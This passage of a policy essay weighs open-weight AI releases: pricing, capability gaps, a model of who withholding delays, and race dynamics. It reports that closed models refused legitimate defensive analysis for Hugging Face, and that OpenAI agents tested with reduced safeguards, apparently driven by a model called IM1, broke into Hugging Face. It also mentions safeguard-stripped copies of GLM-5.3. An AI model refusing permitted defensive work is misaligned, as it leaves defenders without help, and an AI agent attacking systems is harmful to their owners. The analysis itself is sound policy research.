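Competition makes it difficult for hosts to keep the gains, at least while chips are plentiful. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% after March 2026 as cheap Chinese models spread, though its total revenue grew quickly. But most of the customers are companies, and open weights don't determine whether a software company that pays less for AI lowers its own prices or keeps the difference.

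### How people gain from a model they never use

Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would have paid and the price paid. Suppose a translation agency would pay up to $500 a month for a closed model that costs $300, a surplus of $200. Then a developer publishes the weights of a slightly worse model for free. The agency values this model at $350 a month and would pay only $100 for computing, so switching would give it a surplus of $250. To keep the agency's business, the closed supplier has to offer at least the same surplus, so it cuts its price to $250. The agency saves $50 a month without ever running the open-weight model.

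The agency's $50 saving comes out of the supplier's revenue, so society as a whole is no richer. But the lower price may bring in customers who had gone without. A clinic willing to pay at most $270 would buy at $250 but not at $300, gaining $20. The supplier also gains if serving the clinic costs less than $250.

In this example the open-weight model has no users, so any count of use would miss its benefit. Downloads are an even worse measure. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites Meta's announcement of nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models as a sign of demand. One of those downloads might be an automated test that nobody looked at, and another might be a host's copy that serves a million people.

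Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives little evidence that open weights have forced closed suppliers to cut their prices. It analyses traffic through the company's gateway, which passes requests to many models. The average price per token fell 13.6% in July 2026 because customers moved work to cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix, it would have barely changed. Anthropic's tokens went from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average price of everyone else's, partly because its expensive Claude Fable 5 had returned to the market. However, one month gives competitors little time to respond, and Vercel uses list prices, which exclude private discounts.

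There are some signs that open weights lower prices over longer periods. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper versions of their flagship models. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, treats this as part of a price war with Chinese rivals. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla, which signed the letter, attributes this largely to open-weight releases, though better chips and software must also have contributed.

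### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much users could have saved by switching to open-weight models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper than each closed model on OpenRouter and scored higher on a standard test. Where they found one, they calculated the savings from moving all the closed model's traffic to it. For example, Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. Across four tests and three ways of choosing the replacement, the estimated savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on the platform, with a median of 70.6%.

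OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue had to scale the result up. Their preferred estimate of worldwide spending on such services in 2025 was $35.1 billion, and 70.6% of that is $24.8 billion. With other estimates of the market's size, the result could be as high as $48.3 billion. Scaling up this way assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble the rest of the market's customers, which Nagle and Yue call a very strong assumption.

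The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved but did not. To estimate what users of open-weight models did save, Nagle and Yue worked out what they would have paid for the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality. They put the savings at between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. This estimate is much smaller partly because few people used open-weight models, and partly because some cheap closed models would have done nearly as well. The availability of cheap closed models also makes the $24.8 billion a weaker measure of what openness is worth, since some users of GPT-4.1 could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

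A saving also differs from consumer surplus. A bank might pay $2.00 per million tokens instead of $0.18 because it wants an established supplier that it can sue. If having one is worth more to the bank than the $1.82 difference, switching would leave it worse off. Nagle and Yue list several reasons for paying more, including the work of adapting software to a new model and qualities that the tests miss, as well as ignorance of the alternatives. They cannot tell which matter most. In an interview reported in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle confirms that the estimate leaves out switching costs. He is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

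The estimate also leaves out some benefits, such as the value of models that people fine-tune or run on their own machines, and what other developers learn from published weights. It is probably best read as a rough dollar value for everything that kept users with closed models in 2025, only part of which was waste. For scale, Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate that chatbots such as ChatGPT produced $97 billion of consumer surplus, so much of what the public gains from AI evidently does not depend on open weights.

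### Did users switch in 2026?

Users of the big gateways switched quickly. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) tallied OpenRouter's public rankings in mid-2026. *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* (Marchandon, Reuters) reports later figures from the consulting firm Capgemini.

| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Reported by |
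|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 69% | not given | Tunguz |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72% | 27% | Marchandon |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | not given | Infostart |

The September figures imply that an open-weight token on OpenRouter cost about 86% less than a closed one. The gap was almost the same a year earlier, so users seem to have gained mainly by moving to the cheaper models, much as Vercel found in July.

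Some tokens are worth more than others, though. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, but Anthropic received more than 80% of customers' spending on coding agents. Those customers could have switched models by changing one line of code, so they presumably thought the extra quality was worth the price. Carey reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on a demanding test of such agents, while the best open-weight model scored 67.9%. Gateways also attract people who like to switch models, and their data excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

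Capgemini's survey covers some of those companies. It polled 500 executives in ten countries, at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue. Nearly six in ten planned to increase their use of open-weight models over the next year, and 59% said AI spending had run well over budget, by 24% on average. Half would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost. In the firm's 2025 survey, three quarters of executives had preferred proprietary models, according to Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*. Capgemini named supposed security risks, uneven support and the need for more technical skill as obstacles to using open models, according to LeMagIT's *IA : les dirigeants préfèrent les modèles propriétaires*. The two surveys asked different questions, and an executive can prefer closed models and still plan to use more open ones. Capgemini earns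 money by helping companies adopt AI.

### Revolut's 90%

David Abitbol, who runs AI operations at the British digital bank Revolut, says some engineers were spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on AI assistants with little to show for it. In April 2026 the bank began running Z.ai's GLM-5.1 for about 2,000 engineers on 56 Nvidia B200 chips, and later moved to GLM-5.3. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* reports that this cut running costs by as much as 90%, to about $0.30 per million tokens. Revolut still uses closed models for exceptional tasks.

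The figure leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring, according to CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*, and Abitbol did not say whether Revolut bought or rented the chips. It's also unclear what fell by 90%. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* reports that both the price per token and total spending fell to about a tenth of their previous levels, which is possible only if Revolut uses roughly as many tokens as before. But Abitbol says that engineers without token limits began to use AI for debugging and routine tickets as well.

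Some saving still seems very likely. CzechCrunch cites an estimate that the 56 chips would cost between $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Spread over three years and 2,000 engineers, that is about $280 to $370 per engineer per year, less than some of them had been spending in two weeks. Even if electricity, staff and the rest of the servers multiplied that figure several times, there could still be a saving on the heavy users.

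The claims about productivity are weaker. Abitbol reports that engineers spend 60% less time writing code, but Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* notes that the bank did not separate the effect of the new model from that of ending the limits. In OpenAI's customer story *How Revolut raises ambition without lowering the bar*, Abitbol credits OpenAI's Codex with a 30–60% cut. Smaller firms might also struggle to copy the arrangement, because Revolut's team spent months tuning the system to reduce the wait before answers began from more than ten seconds to under two.

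### Switching supplier, and keeping a model when the supplier leaves

With open weights, a customer who is unhappy with a host can move the same model to another host, and the customer's instructions and tests for it will still work. Changing to a different model takes more effort, although gateways have made it much easier for open and closed models alike. Three in five of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a quarter of their model mix during July 2026, so open weights are only part of the reason customers are free to switch.

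Nebius' *Revolut on the Inference Frontier* describes how the bank's financial-crime team tried several open-weight models. DeepSeek R1 could not take in enough text, and Kimi K2 had unstable quotas under heavy load, so the team switched again. Nebius sells hosting and has an interest in telling this story, but the case shows a customer rejecting one model after another while keeping the same host.

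Open weights matter more when a supplier withdraws a model altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for almost three weeks after an order from the American government. Dawn quotes Haitham Mengad, the founder of a music start-up, who realised only then how much he depended on Fable. When Fable 5 came back, its daily traffic on Vercel's gateway returned to almost exactly its old level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Many of the earlier users had presumably rebuilt their products on something else.

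Holding the weights protects a customer from such a withdrawal, but only for the model it already has. Revolut replaced GLM-5.1 within months because a better model appeared, and Z.ai has no obligation to publish its next version. If Z.ai stopped publishing, Revolut would still have GLM-5.3, but that model would gradually fall behind.

### Private use, and what it does not protect against

Privacy is one reason companies run open-weight models themselves. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built an internal chat tool on open-weight models, and one of its directors told the Financial Times that customers' data never goes into closed outside models. But Nagle and Yue met companies that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors.

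Hardware can limit who is able to run a large open model themselves. The GLM model that Revolut started with needs about 380 gigabytes of chip memory to load, plus an estimated 6 to 26 gigabytes for each user, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes. A small clinic can run a weaker model on its own machine or rent a large one from a host. Renting sends patients' data outside the building, but the clinic can choose a host in its own country, which a closed supplier may not offer.

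A downloaded model does not send data back to its maker, as Mengad pointed out to Dawn when he called fears about Chinese models more emotional than rational. But the user cannot verify how the maker trained it, as Digitalic notes. A model trained to avoid or slant certain political subjects will still do so on a server in the United States.

Weak safeguards can also harm honest users. A shop that lets customers chat with GLM-5.3, for example, would be vulnerable to the tricks that Anthropic's testers used. The owner of the weights can correct a fault by retraining the model, but has to find the fault first. Closed models may have hidden biases too, and outsiders have fewer ways to look for them.

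### Small languages and particular trades

A closed developer has little commercial reason to spend money on a language with 50,000 speakers. With open weights, a university or public broadcaster that cares about the language can adapt a model to it. This requires a model that already has some ability in the language or a related one, a collection of texts, a modest amount of computing and fluent speakers to check the results. For a very small language, the texts and speakers may be harder to find than the money. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but the customer loses the fine-tuned model if the developer retires the underlying one.

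Businesses adapt models in the same way. The American telephone company AT&T fine-tunes open models on its own data and says they match or beat closed models on the tasks involved. It handles 45 billion tokens a day. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025, this would cost about $31 million a year with closed models and $4 million with open ones, though AT&T surely pays different rates. Infostart reports that about 40% of AT&T's AI work runs on open models and that AT&T aims to reach 70% within a year.

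### Independent research

Anthropic could test an altered copy of GLM-5.3 only because the weights are public, and Z.ai could not have done the same to Claude. Examining a closed model in that depth requires its developer's cooperation, and the developer can choose who gets access.

The letter's signatories go further and compare models with open-source software, where more readers find more bugs. The comparison holds better for finding faults than for repairing them. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can usually point to the faulty lines and propose new ones, but a fault in a model is spread over billions of numbers, and retraining the model to remove it may cause another. Research on the largest models also requires chips that many universities lack, which is presumably why the signatories ask the government to help with computing power.

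### Dispersed power

If everybody relies on one company's model, that company can set the price, turn customers away, decide which requests the model will answer and watch how people use it. A government that wants to influence any of this need only pressure that company. If thousands of organisations hold the weights, none can cut off the others, and a breach or fault at one does not stop the rest. This is the letter's strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on open-weight models being cheaper or better.

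Foster describes the opposing view, that openness can entrench the leading AI firms. A company that gives a model away may draw developers towards its other products, and users still have to buy or rent chips from a handful of suppliers. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university or non-profit. The public receives copies of the open models but has no say in what the next one will be like.

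Still, no company has dominated the open-weight market for long. Tunguz describes how DeepSeek's early lead on OpenRouter passed to MiniMax and Kimi, before releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the order again. All of these developers are Chinese, and according to Asplund, Chinese open models account for more than half of OpenRouter's use. Nagle expects poor countries to rely on open models, and warns that American influence may wane if only China supplies them. Buyers in those countries benefit from having several suppliers, whatever their nationality, but US officials may not see power as dispersed if all the suppliers are Chinese.

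Open weights reduce a supplier's power over its users, but they also increase the harm those users can do to others, which is the danger raised in the security case. They also would not prevent the concentration of power that Amodei fears most, because a government with a stronger secret model keeps its advantage no matter how many weaker models others can download.

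## Who is delayed when weights are withheld?

Withholding a model's weights delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. A government can train its own model or steal one. A rival company can distil a closed model through its API. A criminal gang can buy access through an intermediary or download a similar model published by someone else. The people who are delayed include hospital IT staff as well as amateur hackers.

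Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model that finds flaws in old software, withholds its weights. A foreign intelligence service already has something equivalent, and a rival's open-weight version is six months away. The intelligence service isn't delayed. A small gang is delayed six months, which is what the developer wanted. So is a water utility outside the developer's access programme, and in that time the intelligence service can search the utility's software with a better tool than the utility has. Withholding may still be right if the gang is the greater danger, but the developer can't know that without comparing the three delays.

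### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People who depend on published weights have to wait out the capability gap, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about three months to eight. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published one in May, the same month in which CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July the British and American government testers both examined GLM-5.2, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Later figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

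| Source and month | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best available on each day from January to May | General, many tests combined | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
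| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Trend across open models | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scores of earlier closed leaders | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | Scores of earlier closed leaders | 177 days |

### Why the figures differ

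Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ partly because they count from different dates. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and put the lag at eight months, counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch counts from the last day when no closed model was better than the open one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, was not released until mid-November. If no other model overtook GPT-5 before then, an open-weight model that matched GPT-5 in late April would be eight months behind by CAISI's method and five by Epoch's.

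Epoch's method also favors the open model. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch recalculates them many times on random resamples of the test results, and it treats the open model as level if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch notes that requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would increase the average gap from four months to six.

The choice of tests can matter even more. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch says open-weight developers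 plausibly do this more.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve a degraded version. Degraded hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

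The gap also depends on the ability being tested. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at every difficulty from novice to expert. AISI then gave it a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI considers the results from these networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

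Estimates of the same ability can also differ. In September, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind closed models in hacking, while Epoch estimated six to seven months in October. They used different tests and perhaps compared it with different closed models, so an official should probably use a range of four to seven months rather than a single number.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI's statistical method gives every AI model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and the odds of success depend only on the difference between the two. Each 400-point increase in a model's score multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, scored 1260. GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better, so on a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed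 about 93% of the time.

Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Other evidence on the trend is mixed. The gap AISI measured in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while the gap Epoch measured in general capabilities grew slightly, from an average of three months to four.

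The past few months may be a poor guide to the next few. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. Epoch adds that closed developers sometimes keep their best model to themselves, so a comparison with public models understates the gap between open and closed models. This matters here because the question is whether substitutes exist for the models that developers withhold.

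### Why the gap is not anybody's delay

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have until the gap closes to repair their systems, because after that anyone may have the same capability without the safeguards. This is useful for planning, but it assumes that everyone gains access on the same date. A state agency that steals a model has the capability before the gap closes, and a small organisation may not have it until long afterwards.

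When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published the weights eleven days after opening hosted access, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerator chips. An intelligence service could presumably start running it within days, while a small hospital would have to rent computing capacity and might need months to approve a host. For those who can rent, price is a small obstacle. AISI estimates that one long attack run on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

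### A model with three groups and four policies

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out the delays group by group. In his mathematical model, a laboratory has trained an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it has to decide how to release it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for substitutes if they can't have it. Opportunistic adversaries mostly don't, but more of them appear as access becomes cheaper and easier. Defenders are many independent organisations and software maintainers. The laboratory can choose from four policies:

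1. Controlled access, where users reach the model only through a service or with approval.
2. A defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later.
3. Safeguarded open weights, which the laboratory publishes at once with refusals in place.
4. Minimally restricted open weights, which it publishes at once with few safeguards.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random wait. Commey assumes that the waits are exponential, so the chance of finding a substitute next month is the same however long the group has already waited. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and distillation, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

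He then measures how much access each group has over time, giving less weight to later access. With a discount rate ρ, access that begins immediately and never ends is worth 1/ρ discounted years. Under withholding, a group's expected access is worth A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), so each group loses 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years. Under this formula, adversaries have more expected access than defenders if and only if their rate λ is higher.

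Policymakers may care more about what a group can do by a particular date. If the group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the model would be worth q to the group, release adds an expected q × e^(−λt) by that date. This is small for a group that would very probably have found a substitute by then.

### The baseline, worked through

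Commey's baseline sets the adversaries' rate at 0.95 a year, the defenders' at 0.70 and the discount rate at 0.35. The formulas then give the following results, with the last row assuming that the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1):

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Discounted access if the laboratory publishes at once | 2.86 years | 2.86 years |
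| Discounted access if it withholds | 2.09 years | 1.90 years |
| Access lost to withholding | 0.77 years | 0.95 years |
| Chance of having a substitute within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Gain from release, one year on | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Withholding the weights reduces access for both defenders and adversaries, but defenders lose more, which gives adversaries an advantage of 0.18 discounted years, or about two months. This isn't enough to justify release, because the model could still be too dangerous to publish. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no substitutes, so with q = 1, release adds nearly 1.0 to what each of them can do, at least twice what it adds for either of the other groups.

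The advantage also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In Commey's baseline, it is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, releasing the model adds more to adversaries for about the first seven months, but more to defenders a year after release. Two officials could therefore accept these numbers and still disagree because one is planning for the next few months and the other for the next two years.

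Commey also gives a case where release clearly helps attackers more. He sets the adversaries' rate at 0.2 and the defenders' at 1.5, so adversaries wait five years on average and defenders eight months. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.82 for adversaries after one year and 0.22 for defenders, so adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much. This might describe a field where attackers are small groups that can't steal or distil a model, while most defenders can soon get approved access to another closed model.

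At the other extreme, a state may already have an equivalent model, perhaps one it trained in secret. Withholding weights then does not delay that state, and can be justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh what defenders and the public lose.

Commey treats adversaries' and defenders' waits as independent, but the most visible kind of substitute, an open-weight model from a rival, reaches both groups on the same day. Suppose that, on top of the baseline routes, rivals publish an adequate substitute after an average of four months. This adds 3 per year to both rates and shrinks the adversaries' advantage from about two months to about five days. Frequent open releases by others therefore weaken both the security argument for withholding and the complaint that withholding leaves defenders behind. Differences in hardware and skill would restore some of the advantage.

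### When a defender-first window works

A defender-first window is meant to give defenders the model while keeping it from attackers. It protects defenders only once they have finished their repairs, which can take much longer than getting access. For the window to give them an exclusive head start, they have to finish before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Commey also assigns a rate, μ, to defenders' repairs, so protection takes an average of 1/μ years to deploy. If the adversaries' rate is λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). His baseline μ is 2.5, which means an average of nearly five months. A one-year window then works about 70% of the time, a three-month window 42% and a two-week window 9%. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would be far too short by this standard, although Z.ai used it mainly for safety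 testing.

Lengthening the window soon stops helping, because the chance of success can't exceed μ/(μ + λ), which is about 72% in the baseline. If adversaries found substitutes after four months on average, roughly the general gap that Epoch measured, the chance of success with a one-year window would fall from 70% to 45%. In a harsher case, Commey assumes defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year window then works 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

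Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is an example of a fast defender. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) describes how its developers used Mythos Preview and other AI models to find and fix an unprecedented number of security bugs. They fixed these bugs months before GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on the test of Chrome exploits. SecurityWeek counts 271 bugs but notes that the official advisory credits Claude with only three publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, which suggests that many of the others were minor. Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs.

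Firefox is also an easy case, because one organisation controls the code and has the staff to repair it. The formula describes a single representative defender, so it cannot represent a window that protects browsers but leaves out hospital software. Commey accounts for this separately with a value for defensive reach, set at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during the window and 1.00 after public release. These values reflect the view that defenders outside a selected group know their own code, languages and networks better than the group does. That seems plausible for volunteers who maintain small projects, but nobody has measured it.

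### Which policy comes out ahead

Commey compares the four policies by adding up the benefits to the public, then subtracting the harm from attacks and misuse and a one-time penalty because published weights cannot be recalled. Harm rises at an increasing rate as adversaries' capability pulls ahead of defenders'. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards will still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. The 62% figure may be optimistic, given how soon altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared.

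He also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy did best in each. The table gives each policy's baseline welfare score, where less negative is better, and the share of combinations in which it did best.

| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share won, main ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
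| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so he advises against reading it as a recommendation. It is also only slightly better than publishing safeguarded weights immediately.

The shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones, almost as many as safeguarded open weights. Open release wins most often in all three sets of ranges, but that tells us very little about the world. Commey says that the shares are not probabilities and that the inputs are illustrative, not estimates from data.

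How many amateurs would misuse the model and how much everyone else would gain from its release matter at least as much as how long withholding the weights delays a foreign state. Controlled access wins 25.3% of combinations in the quarter of the range where adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest, and falls from 31.5% in the lowest quarter for the extra benefits of release to 6.5% in the highest.

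The baseline ranking also depends on a generous assumption that safeguarded open weights bring the public more than four times as much benefit a year as controlled access (0.34 compared with 0.08). If release brought no extra benefit and everything else stayed the same, controlled access would score best of the four options. Someone who doubts the evidence on prices, privacy and research could therefore accept the whole argument about delay and still prefer to withhold the weights.

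The model is most useful for showing what people would have to measure. The missing quantities Commey lists include how long sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders take to get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would act only because the weights were public. Officials could use the capability gap as a starting point, but it doesn't provide any of these numbers.

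He also wants to know how often a closed provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. On that question there is one well-known incident.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The incident is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, when closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. Commey gives more detail from the two companies' published accounts. OpenAI was testing the agents with reduced safeguards and later identified an unreleased research model, which it calls IM1, as the main driver of the break-in. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened and identify which passwords and keys the attack had exposed.

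The closed models, whose providers Hugging Face did not name, refused requests containing real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the evidence never went to an outside AI company.

This shows that a defender can pay for access to closed models, be unable to use them during an attack, and use a model with public weights instead. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only in June. If the attack had come in the spring, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker open model.

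It is harder to say how much the open weights themselves contributed. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse the work. In CAISI's tests, it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it did not refuse to develop exploits when no such purpose was given. A closed model with equally light safeguards would presumably have analysed the attack too. But keeping the evidence inside the company required a model running on Hugging Face's own machines.

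We can't tell from one incident how often closed models refuse such work, how quickly a provider would lift the block for a known customer, or how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. To find out, researchers would have to give matched teams the same incident but different models. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, since it employs experts in running open-weight models. A hospital in the same position might have had neither the staff nor the hardware to switch to one.

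The incident also doesn't settle whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's claim holds only if other defenders install those systems, and Commey's window formula shows how much depends on how quickly they do so.

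Hugging Face recommended that closed providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work the closed models reject. Commey suggests that this could be a model whose weights the developer gives to selected operators without publishing them, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. Either arrangement might have met Hugging Face's need without giving the weights to everyone, but only if it had been in place before the attack.

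## Does open release set off a race to the bottom?

In a race to the bottom, each party lowers its safety standards because others do or may. People who blame open release for such a race may be making any of three claims:

- Developers test less because open-weight followers have shrunk their lead.
- Safeguards lose their effect because users whom one model refuses move to a laxer one.
- Governments relax their rules because models from elsewhere remain available.

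Any of these claims could be true without the others. A developer might keep all its tests while the people it refuses go elsewhere, and a government might drop a rule even though no developer has weakened its safety practices. Most of the formal theory concerns the claim about developers, so we start there.

### The standard model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their race works as follows:

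- Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

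Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, so a team gains little by skimping on safety, but a weak team can win by taking risks when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own safety level. It depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). If every team knows every team's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. Safety is capped at 1 in each case.

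With µ = 1 and e = 0.8, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 59% | 79% |

These percentages describe an imaginary race and aren't forecasts. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that can see a close rival also sees how much it could gain by cutting precautions slightly. Adding teams usually increases the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

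### Two teams and a shrinking lead

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 0.8. The leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.5, so the lead is 0.4.

If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is only 0.1, and the follower can win with any safety level below 0.4. Winning with a level just below 0.4 is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the follower will lower its safety level and win. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.5. The follower would then have to go below 0.1 to win, which is worth no more to it than the leader's victory (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

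Now suppose the follower's capability rises to 0.7, which halves the lead to 0.2. The leader's safety level also halves, to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The follower still loses, but the threat that it might win makes the leader less careful. If enmity also fell by half, to 0.4, the leader could return to a safety level of 0.5.

### What published weights would change in this race

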